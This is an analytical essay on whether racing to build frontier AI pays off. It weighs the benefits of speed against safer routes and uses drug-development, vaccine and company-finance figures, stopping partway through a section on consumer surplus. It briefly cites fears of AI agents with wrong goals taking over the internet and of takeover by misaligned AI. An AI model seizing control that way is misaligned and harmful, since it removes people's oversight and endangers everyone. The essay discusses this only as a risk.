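# Who gains from faster frontier AI development, and whether safer routes could bring the same benefits

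## The argument for racing and the terms it uses

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies compete to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many people inside and outside these companies believe that later systems could cure diseases and make the world much richer, and many of them also believe that those systems could cause a catastrophe. People who defend going fast usually argue that the expected benefits exceed the risks. Whether this argument works depends on who would receive the benefits and whether a slower or safer route could also deliver them, but it often leaves out both questions.

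The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agree about the hopes and dangers of AI but disagree about how fast to develop it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines doctors regrowing the lost neurons of Alzheimer's patients, and accepts that the AI behind such medicine might kill everyone. For many settings, the best course in his models is to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause briefly before full use, though he adds that the models alone don't settle policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents with the wrong goals could take over the entire internet, and he wants developers to slow down now. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,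 Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, wants to go much slower. He calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, and argues that getting the risk very low will take many years.

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and Amodei says this has drastically sped up progress since about summer 2026. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, on 30 November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The same day, OpenAI, which had paused much of its own training in September, called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence.

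### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as capable as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), uses a stricter definition, under which a system must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and also act on its own, over long periods, in pursuit of complex goals. Anyone who argues from the benefits of AGI in this stricter sense still has to show that the benefits require a system that acts on its own, since one that only answers questions might provide some of them.

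Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it might be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs. Bostrom doesn't distinguish precisely between AGI and superintelligence because he thinks his conclusions don't depend on the distinction.

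Racing means developing advanced AI with the main aim of getting there before rivals, and accepting more risk to do so. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a racer prioritizes avoiding rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own work, and slowing the work of its competitors. A developer can move fast without racing. It might have no rivals and hurry because sick people are waiting. Having rivals doesn't make a developer a racer either, since it might still stop when a safety test goes badly.

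The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives. Most of the disagreement is about which outcomes to include in the sum and whose lives to count.

The benefit of speed is what people gain from having a technology sooner, rather than from having it at all. Suppose a vaccine would save a million lives a year. If it arrives in 2035 instead of 2040, the benefit of speed is five million lives. The lives it saves after 2040 are a benefit of having the vaccine, since it would save them on either schedule. For a patient who would otherwise die in 2037, the benefit of speed is the whole benefit of the vaccine, because 2040 would be too late, which is why arguments about speed so often become arguments about the old and the ill.

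A less risky route is a way to get similar benefits with a lower chance of catastrophe. It could mean developing the same systems more slowly, building more limited systems, or pursuing medicine and economic growth without any new AI.

How much delay is worth accepting depends heavily on which of two ethical views one holds. The person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of possible future people, including those who will exist only if a particular choice is made. The two views differ most over existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. On the person-affecting view, extinction means the loss of about eight billion lives, most of which would have ended within a century anyway, while on the impersonal view it also means the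 loss of every later generation. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and finds that fairly high risks are often worth accepting. He also cites his 2003 work, which showed that on the impersonal view even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk.

### Six premises

Defenders of speed rarely write their argument out in full. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

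1. Advanced AI would bring very large benefits.
2. Having it sooner secures more of those benefits.
3. The benefits reach the people whose welfare the argument counts.
4. No less risky route yields comparable benefits.
5. The benefits outweigh the risk that racing adds.
6. If we hold back, a rival will build it first, and that is worse.

The conclusion is that racing has the highest expected value of all the options open to us.

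Almost nobody in this debate rejects premise 1, the claim that the benefits would be large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they still list faster growth, cures for diseases and slower ageing among the likely gains from AI that follows human intentions and that people use for good. On its own, premise 1 supports building the technology at some point. The case for building it soon comes from premise 2, which they state on the other side's behalf: all else being equal, it is better to have such benefits earlier. People die while they wait, about 170,000 a day from all causes by Bostrom's count. But all else is not equal if an earlier system is also more dangerous.

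Premise 3, about who receives the benefits, gets the least attention of the six. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason than others to want AGI early, because they stand to lose more by waiting, but he says little about who would actually receive the gains. He notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might make outsized profits, but he places both questions outside the scope of his paper. His basic calculation gives everyone who survives the same long life. This simplification is reasonable in a paper about timing, but it means that one of the most careful recent defences of an early launch assumes premise 3 without arguing for it.

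Premise 4 would be weaker if effective anti-ageing treatments came from a less risky route, either more limited AI or medical research without AI. Bostrom notes that the best date for launching AGI could then be considerably later.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that the chance of disaster, which premise 5 seems to treat as a single number, depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. If he's right, nobody can say whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks without first specifying how it is built. Racing is probably among the riskier ways to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five separate routes to catastrophe, including a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse,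 and a preventive war by a country afraid of losing. Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions would by itself remove only the risk of takeover.

### The welfare version and the rivalry version

The six premises contain two arguments that people often conflate. The welfare argument uses premises 1 to 5 and does not assume a rival, so it would apply even to a single world government deciding when to launch.

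Bostrom gives the fullest recent version of the welfare argument. Critics have compared building AGI to Russian roulette, and he replies with the analogy of a patient who has severe heart disease. Without surgery, she faces a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. With surgery, she might die on the table, but if she lives she gains many healthy years. Her decision depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon will become available, just as the decision to build AGI depends partly on whether a less risky route will. The analogy is a good reply to people who treat the present as safe. It is weaker on premise 3, because the patient both takes the risk and receives the full benefit. A person in a poor country would share fully in a global catastrophe but might not get an equal share of AGI's benefits.

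The rivalry version rests mainly on premise 6. Its advocates include the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum trace this version to four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
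- Whoever controls it while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that lead.
- Some other actor is already racing or is likely to start.

They also point out that this is an argument from national self-interest. To make it a moral argument, its defenders must add that their own side's victory would be much better for the world as a whole. The "we" in premise 6 usually means the United States, while in the welfare version it means everyone alive. Someone who switches between the two can cite the world's gains to make the benefits look large and one country's fears to make racing look urgent.

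Writers often combine the two versions. Amodei rejects a halt both because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and because he thinks the benefits are great. He does not advocate racing in the sense defined above, since the same essay argues for slowing down. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and cites scientific discovery and new treatments alongside national security.

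The rival can also be another company. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, rather than concluding that everyone should race.

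The strength of premise 6 depends on what the rival would really do. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common view that China would carry on at about the same rate and eventually take the lead. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely after American work. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have fewer recent ones to learn from, so both sides might slow. This estimate favours modest delays, but it is much less reassuring about the many years that Lifland thinks safety needs. He accepts that the American lead is nowhere near that long, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. Premise 6 therefore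 looks doubtful as an objection to a delay of some months, and much stronger as an objection to one country stopping alone for a decade.

### Better than nothing, and better than the alternatives

A defender of racing needs to show that it beats slower, safer routes as well as doing nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that life as it is now is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth 0, and success with advanced AI is worth 1,000 if it comes quickly but 900 if it comes later, because some people will have died waiting.

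| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Value if it succeeds | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Race | 20% | 1,000 | 800 |
| Develop more slowly | 5% | 900 | 855 |

With these numbers, racing is eight times better than building nothing, but it is still the wrong choice because the slower route is even better. Racing would beat building nothing at any risk below 90%, so that comparison is almost no help in deciding how fast to build. The slower route is better than racing only if the delay cuts the risk below about 11%. If the delay cut the risk only to 15%, the slower route's expected value would be 765, which is lower than racing's.

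Bostrom's best-known figure comes from comparing an immediate launch of superintelligence with never launching it. Assuming people would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, he finds that launching at once is better as long as the chance of universal death is below about 97%. He offers this as a first step and then asks when to launch, which brings in slower options. The 97% figure alone doesn't support racing, because it doesn't compare racing with those options.

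People who accept the rivalry version of the argument will say that the option in the last row of the table is unavailable, because a country that slows down gets a rival's AI instead of a later, safer one of its own. If they are right, the expected value of going slower has to include the chance that a rival wins and the damage that would follow. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country's own conduct affects whether its opponent races, so a government that races because it expects a race may help to bring one about.

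## What is gained by having advanced AI sooner

In the table above, slower development was worth 900 rather than 1,000 because some people would die waiting. Premise 2, the claim that having advanced AI sooner secures more of its benefits, depends on how large that loss is. People tend to overstate it by crediting an early cure with every life it will ever save.

### What an earlier cure saves

Suppose, as in the vaccine example above, that a disease kills one million people a year, but that a cure takes ten years to find, test and manufacture after AI arrives. Patients then get the cure in 2040 if AI arrives in 2030, and in 2045 if it arrives in 2035. By 2145 the earlier cure will have saved 105 million people and the later one 100 million, so getting AI five years sooner still saves five million lives. Bringing the cure forward by T years saves T million people, no matter how long doctors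 go on using it.

The ten years of work don't reduce this number, but they change which people a delay to AI would harm. In this example, the delay harms people who would be dying of the disease a decade after AI arrives, many of whom are still healthy. It doesn't harm people who are already close to death when AI arrives, because a patient who would die in 2036 dies on both schedules.

Slow access works in much the same way. If the cure takes ten years to reach everyone, many people die during those years on either schedule, so the earlier start still saves five million people in the end. If the cure never reaches half of the patients, the earlier start saves only 2.5 million.

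Vaccination gives a sense of how much is gained when a medical advance comes a year sooner. OpenAI, in making its case for faster medical research, credits vaccines against 14 pathogens with saving 154 million lives over 50 years, or about three million a year. Starting the whole programme a year earlier would have saved roughly three million more people, about a fiftieth of the total.

### How many of the 170,000 daily deaths AI could prevent

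Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. That total is an upper limit on the deaths that a year's delay to AI could cause, since it includes car crashes, murders, and deaths from illnesses that doctors already know how to prevent or treat.

To turn this upper bound into an estimate, we need to know what share of these deaths AI-driven medicine could prevent, and what share of those people it would reach. Suppose, for illustration, that both shares are one half. Then a day's delay would lead to about 42,500 more deaths, and a year's delay to about 15.5 million. These figures are a quarter of Bostrom's, but still far too large to dismiss. However, nobody knows the true shares, and the additional deaths would come years after AI arrives.

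The benefit of preventing a death also depends on how long the person then lives. A 90-year-old cured of cancer will probably die of something else fairly soon, so curing one disease may gain her only a few years. The gain is far larger if medicine also slows or reverses ageing. Bostrom's long post-AI lifespans assume that it does, so his case for speed depends much more on treating ageing than on curing particular diseases.

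### Amodei's compressed century

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can carry out tasks lasting weeks on its own. Once such AI exists, he guesses, it could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He expects this to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan to about 150, though he warns that existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse.

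He claims that biology makes about one major discovery a year, such as gene editing with CRISPR or mRNA vaccines, and that these arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of these discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

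This is decent evidence that some discoveries could have come sooner if someone clever enough had worked on them. It is weaker evidence about biology as a whole, because a list of famous successes leaves out the problems that clever people spent decades on and couldn't solve because they lacked data.

Amodei grants that progress faces several bottlenecks. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Good data is often missing. Some biological systems may be too complex for anyone to predict, and laws and habits slow the use of what researchers find. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. But he expects AI to get round many of these bottlenecks over time, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

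Even if his forecast is right, most of the benefit of the compressed century comes from having AI at all, rather than from having it sooner. Suppose a cure is 50 years away at the ordinary pace of research, and AI makes research ten times as fast. If AI arrives now, the cure takes five years. If AI arrives five years from now, ordinary research will have covered five of the 50 years by then, and AI will cover the other 45 in four and a half, so the cure will take nine and a half years in total. For a disease that kills a million people a year, having AI now saves 45 million lives compared with never having it, and 4.5 million compared with having it five years later.

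### Trials and access

Amodei allows roughly one year for taking a drug through clinical trials. That phase now takes a median of 8.3 years, and the whole path from choosing a biological target to approval usually takes 10 to 15, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing drugs.

Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, researchers need a huge trial to tell its effect from chance. By a standard statistical rule, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. He points out that mRNA vaccines against COVID won approval in nine months. His argument is good for illnesses that kill or clear up quickly, but weaker for drugs meant to prevent Alzheimer's or slow ageing,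 because researchers have to wait to see whether the people who take them stay well. He accepts that ageing takes decades, and he hopes for reliable biomarkers, which are measurable signs of ageing that could stand in for the final result.

So far, AI has mainly sped up the work that comes before trials. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. AI identified the drug's target and designed its molecule. Its developers took 18 months to go from choosing the target to nominating a candidate for preclinical testing, which would have taken three to four years with traditional methods. That saved about two of the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug. Rentosertib then improved patients' lung function in a mid-stage trial, but the trial had only 71 patients.

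Drugs are tested mainly for safety in phase 1 trials, for signs that they work in phase 2, and on a larger group in phase 3. AI-generated drugs have so far done much better in phase 1 than in phase 2. *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer research, reports that 21 of the 24 AI-generated molecules that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded, against a historical rate of 40 to 65%. Only about 40% succeeded in phase 2, where the sample was even smaller.

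*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, offers an explanation. Success in phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which AI doesn't yet seem to predict any better than people do. Even the phase 1 result may overstate AI's advantage. Bender and colleagues, whose criticism appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most of these programmes work on well-understood diseases and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

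PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more favourable estimate, with phase 2 success at 45% for biotech companies built around AI, compared with 29% across the industry. That 45% is close to the reviews' 40%, so the disagreement is mostly about which baseline to use. The reviews' figure is no improvement on a historical rate near 40%, while 45% looks impressive against an industry rate of 29%. With so few drugs, either reading could be right.

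Improving success in phase 1 alone brings a modest gain. If about 10% of drugs that enter trials win approval, and AI raises the phase 1 success rate from 70% to 90% but leaves later success rates unchanged, the approval rate rises to about 13%.

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not given full approval to any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. People dispute whether it counts, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, lists several setbacks for other candidates, including the limited benefit that Recursion reported for its drug REC-994.

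AI might also help with the trials themselves. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* describes a Danish start-up, BioinvestGPT, that simulates how patients will respond to a drug. In July 2026 the company shared its predictions for several high-profile trials before the results were known, and it has been right about five of the six reported so far. Six trials are too few to show much, but a reliable simulation would spare companies years of work on drugs that fail. Drugs that did well in the simulation would still need a trial on real patients, at least under current rules. KSL cites a McKinsey report that found spending on AI drug discovery is currently concentrated on designing molecules rather than on proving that they work, which is the bottleneck.

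Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply to Amodei, distinguishes a drug's chance of success from the speed of its trial. A better molecule is more likely to succeed, but someone still has to run the trial. The article also points out that AI needs rich data from human patients before it can design much better drugs, and much of that data has to come from small early trials.

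None of these drugs came from anything like a country of geniuses, so their record can't refute Amodei's forecast. It does suggest that designing molecules was never the hardest part. If human data is the bottleneck, hospitals and researchers can use a delay to AI to collect data and build trial capacity. Suppose that in the earlier example, five extra years of preparation cut the work after 2035 from ten years to seven. The later cure would arrive in 2042 rather than 2045, and the benefit of speed would fall from five million lives to two million. It would fall further if researchers could find the cure with specialised AI for biology instead of waiting for more general systems.

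A drug also has to reach the people who need it. Amodei thinks medicine has an unusually good record of this, since doctors generally use drugs that work. For the poorest countries, he guesses perhaps half of the health benefits from AI would arrive within 5 to 10 years, and only with a huge effort by governments, charities and AI companies. He is less confident about this than about the science.

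### Delay and the whole future

The numbers so far cover only people who are alive now or will be soon. On the impersonal view, the loss from delay at first seems far greater. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) imagines a civilisation that spreads through the Virgo Supercluster, a region of about ten trillion stars. If each star supported ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the region would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

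Bostrom concludes that this argument favours safety over speed, although it appears to strongly favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would probably last years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses a hundred-millionth of it, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of ten million years, and Bostrom puts the figure at over 10 million. On this view, a century's delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

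The tradeoff between delay and extinction risk is very different if only existing people count. One percentage point of extinction risk then equals about 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. If AI would otherwise have prevented all 62 million deaths a year, a delay of about 16 months would lead to as many deaths. If it would have prevented the 15.5 million in the illustration above, the delay would be about five years. This rough count values all lives equally regardless of age, a simplification that Bostrom's 2026 models refine. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that speed matters much more on this view, because the people alive today, and not just humanity, must survive to enjoy advanced technology.

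In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice to count only existing people in 2026. He also points out that many existing people, himself included, care about future generations. If so, even someone who counts only living people should give some weight to the loss that extinction would bring, because many living people want to prevent it.

### Moving progress earlier and making it better

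In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord works out when an earlier start adds lasting value. He represents the future as a curve of the value humanity produces each year, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. An "advancement" shifts the curve to the left, meaning humanity reaches every stage a little sooner.

The value of moving progress forward depends on how humanity's future ends. If it ends on a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out, moving progress forward by a year replaces one year at today's level with one at the final level. The gain is the final level minus the present level, multiplied by the length of the shift. If a year is worth 1 now and 10 at the end, a one-year shift gains 9.

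But if humanity's own progress brings about its end, for example through an invention that destroys it, then advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year sooner. Humanity still goes through all the later stages, but it loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in return, so the shift has a value of −1. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Ord argues that the historical evidence of rising living standards can't settle whether faster progress is good, because it doesn't show whether progress also brings the end closer. He stresses that he isn't arguing that progress is bad.

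Even in the favourable case, one year's advancement is worth 9 whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million. By contrast, a permanent improvement that raised the value of every year by just 0.01 would be worth 10,000 over a million years. Ord calls this kind of improvement a "gain", and better values or institutions might bring one about.

Defenders of speed might reply that AI would permanently raise the rate of progress, not just shift the curve. Ord calls this a "speed-up", and it can be worth much more than an advancement. But he notes that if a speed-up is bound to happen eventually, making it happen now only brings it forward. Farming, for instance, arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably gave humanity a head start rather than a permanently faster pace. If somebody will build advanced AI within a few decades anyway, building it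 five years sooner would probably also give humanity only a head start.

In Ord's basic model, all kinds of progress happen earlier by the same amount. Racing makes AI systems powerful sooner, while safety research and laws may stay closer to their old schedule. This is probably worse than bringing everything forward equally, because the dangerous technology would arrive when people are less ready for it. An earlier start could still add lasting value if it led to better institutions or values that a later start would not have produced, or if it shortened humanity's exposure to other dangers.

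### What waiting costs for good

Some of the harm from delay is permanent. If AI makes people richer five years late, a wealthier society could compensate them afterwards, but it can't compensate someone who died in the meantime. This is the best reason not to treat delay as mere postponement, provided earlier AI would have saved that person. It doesn't settle the matter in favour of speed, because extinction is also permanent and would kill the people that faster development was meant to save, along with everyone else.

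Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe either, because other new technologies look set to increase existential risk. He thinks superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. He also cites a 2020 argument by Aschenbrenner that faster growth can shorten a "time of perils", in which humanity can build doomsday weapons but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. This reply also applies on the impersonal view, because an extinction that AI would have prevented also destroys the whole future.

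If these other dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and AI would remove them completely, a five-year delay would add about half a percentage point of risk. The delay would improve humanity's chances of survival only if it cut the risk from AI by more than that.

It is much less clear that AI would remove these dangers than that it would help medicine. Ord notes that the risk of extinction from natural causes is small and that progress seems to be introducing larger risks. Amodei, though optimistic about health, sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace, because both sides in a conflict can use it. If AI removed only half of the outside danger, the five-year delay would add 0.25 percentage points of risk instead of 0.5.

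## Who gains from AI today

Premise 3 is that the benefits of advanced AI reach the people whose welfare is counted in the argument for speed. Nobody can test this yet for cures or longer lives, because the AI that might bring them doesn't exist. But about a billion people already use AI systems every week, companies sell them, and some workers compete with them. So we can see how the gains from today's AI are divided, and ask whether that division is likely to last.

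### How one product's value divides

A company's profit is what it earns from sales minus what it spends. Consumer surplus is the most users would have paid for something minus what they did pay. A wage effect is a rise or fall in what workers earn.

Suppose a translator charges $50 a document and translates 1,000 documents a year for customers who would pay up to $60 for each one. An AI developer then offers equally good translations for $10 each, and every customer switches. The developer spends $6,000 of its $10,000 in sales on chips and $1,000 on other things. The chips cost their supplier $2,000 to make. The translator finds another job that pays $30,000.

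| Who | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users (consumer surplus) | $10,000 | $50,000 | +$40,000 |
| AI developer (profit) | $0 | $3,000 | +$3,000 |
| Chip supplier (profit) | $0 | $4,000 | +$4,000 |
| Translator (earnings) | $50,000 | $30,000 | −$20,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $87,000 | +$27,000 |

The users' gain is larger than the total gain, because half of it comes at the translator's expense. If the developer had no competitors, it could charge $45 instead of $10. The users would then gain only $5,000 and the developer $38,000, while the total gain would still be $27,000. An estimate of the total gain therefore doesn't show who benefits, and an estimate of consumer surplus leaves out workers' losses.

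### What developers and their suppliers earn

Anthropic's accounts are public because it sold shares on the stock market in November 2026. Its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion.

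*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of this is a $72.4 billion accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can exchange for shares became more valuable as the company did. Financial Express puts the operating loss for the same six months at $693 million. Anthropic had another $567 million operating loss in the third quarter, so over nine months it lost about four cents on each dollar of sales.

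OpenAI is much further from making a profit. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. These figures are less certain than Anthropic's because they come from investor documents that *The Wall Street Journal* viewed, and *The Information*'s report on the same results cites an unnamed source. The journalist Ed Zitron published the 2025 figures, a loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion. The *Financial Times* verified them, but Cape Fear Advisors still treat them as reported rather than filed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

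Estimates of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, deserve the most caution. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company put it at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Comparisons with Anthropic are also rough, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some of those sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

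Much of AI developers' money goes to suppliers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, equal to 55% of its revenue. Payments to Microsoft made up close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, including $89 billion from data centres. Nvidia's total revenue was more than three times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter. Unlike OpenAI, Nvidia also makes very large profits.

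So far, the suppliers have earned more from AI than the developers have. The developers' owners have become rich mainly because investors expect profits later. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and was worth around $2 trillion when trading opened. The share price then fell from $111.50 to just over $97 by the end of the day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). At the offer price of $83, the stake of about 10% held by Amodei and his six co-founders was worth nearly $150 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

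Some of this wealth may reach other people. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that 5% of the shares will go to a public benefit fund, which would be about $75 billion at the offer price. But seven technology companies that supply Anthropic, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought shares in a separate $26 billion sale, so they will gain both from Anthropic's spending and from any profits it makes.

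### How much innovators usually keep

Past inventions give some idea of whether developers will keep most of AI's value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises his method.

Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He reasoned that if innovators kept most of the value they created, their profits would rise as productivity grew, and prices would fall relatively little. To estimate their share, he counted only profit above the normal return on investment and risk. In his model, innovators receive 7% of the benefit in the first year, and this extra profit shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and competitors copy or improve on the idea.

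Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year to society. The innovator would keep $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second, and less than $1 million in the tenth, while everyone else would go on benefiting. Over the invention's whole life, the innovator would keep about 2.2% of its value. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators keep a tiny fraction.

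He also used the model to explain the technology bubble of the late 1990s. If internet and computer companies could have kept 90% of the value they were creating, their market value should have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Using his own estimates of what innovators keep, the increase should have been about $400 billion. Investors have overestimated future profits in this way before, so Anthropic's share price may not be a reliable measure of its future profits.

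Competition among AI developers suggests that Nordhaus's result might also hold for AI. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge fell about 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to $0.07 by October 2024. OpenAI has since cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic. A customer who needs only last year's capability can usually get it for much less this year, which leaves developers little time to profit from each advance.

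Developers may also have to spend whatever they earn on staying ahead. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. If a developer takes its profits instead of reinvesting them, its rivals catch up. The article compares this with EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s but needed a rescue by 1980.

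The main reason for doubt is that frontier AI could become a natural monopoly, a market in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but answering one more question is cheap. More users also provide more data, which can lead to better models and still more users. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (*Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*) argue that rising costs reduce the number of companies a market of a given size can support, although a growing market can support more. They also worry about the links between developers, chip makers and cloud companies.

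Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject this view, and the market's short history mostly supports them. In September 2024, Korinek and Vipra themselves found prices so low that leading developers could barely cover the cost of running their models. Fourteen companies had matched or beaten the original GPT-4 within a year of its release. In 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales, which would be surprising if the early leader had an unbeatable advantage. But a few very large companies can compete with each other and still make high profits, especially if the cost of training keeps newcomers out.

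The gains could also go to large companies that use or supply AI, rather than to its inventors. The economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that large, vertically integrated firms initially captured the gains in almost every technological revolution, including the railways and the internet. Daco's claim is compatible with Nordhaus's work, which measured what innovators keep over the long run.

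Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is also an average over very different industries. Weather forecasters keep almost none of the value they create, because anyone can use what they learn. Drug companies have strong patents and may keep a large part of it. The case for faster AI development relies heavily on medicine, so 2.2% may be much too low for the benefits that matter most to that case. Patients who can't afford a new drug may die before its patent expires.

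### What users gain

The best evidence on users comes from surveys that ask people how much money they would need to give up AI. For *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked American users in July 2025 and March 2026 whether they would give up tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month in exchange for a payment. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated the tools' value to users from the share who refused each amount. Because people who give up a paid subscription also stop paying for it, these estimates measure consumer surplus rather than total value.

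| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users in the US | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

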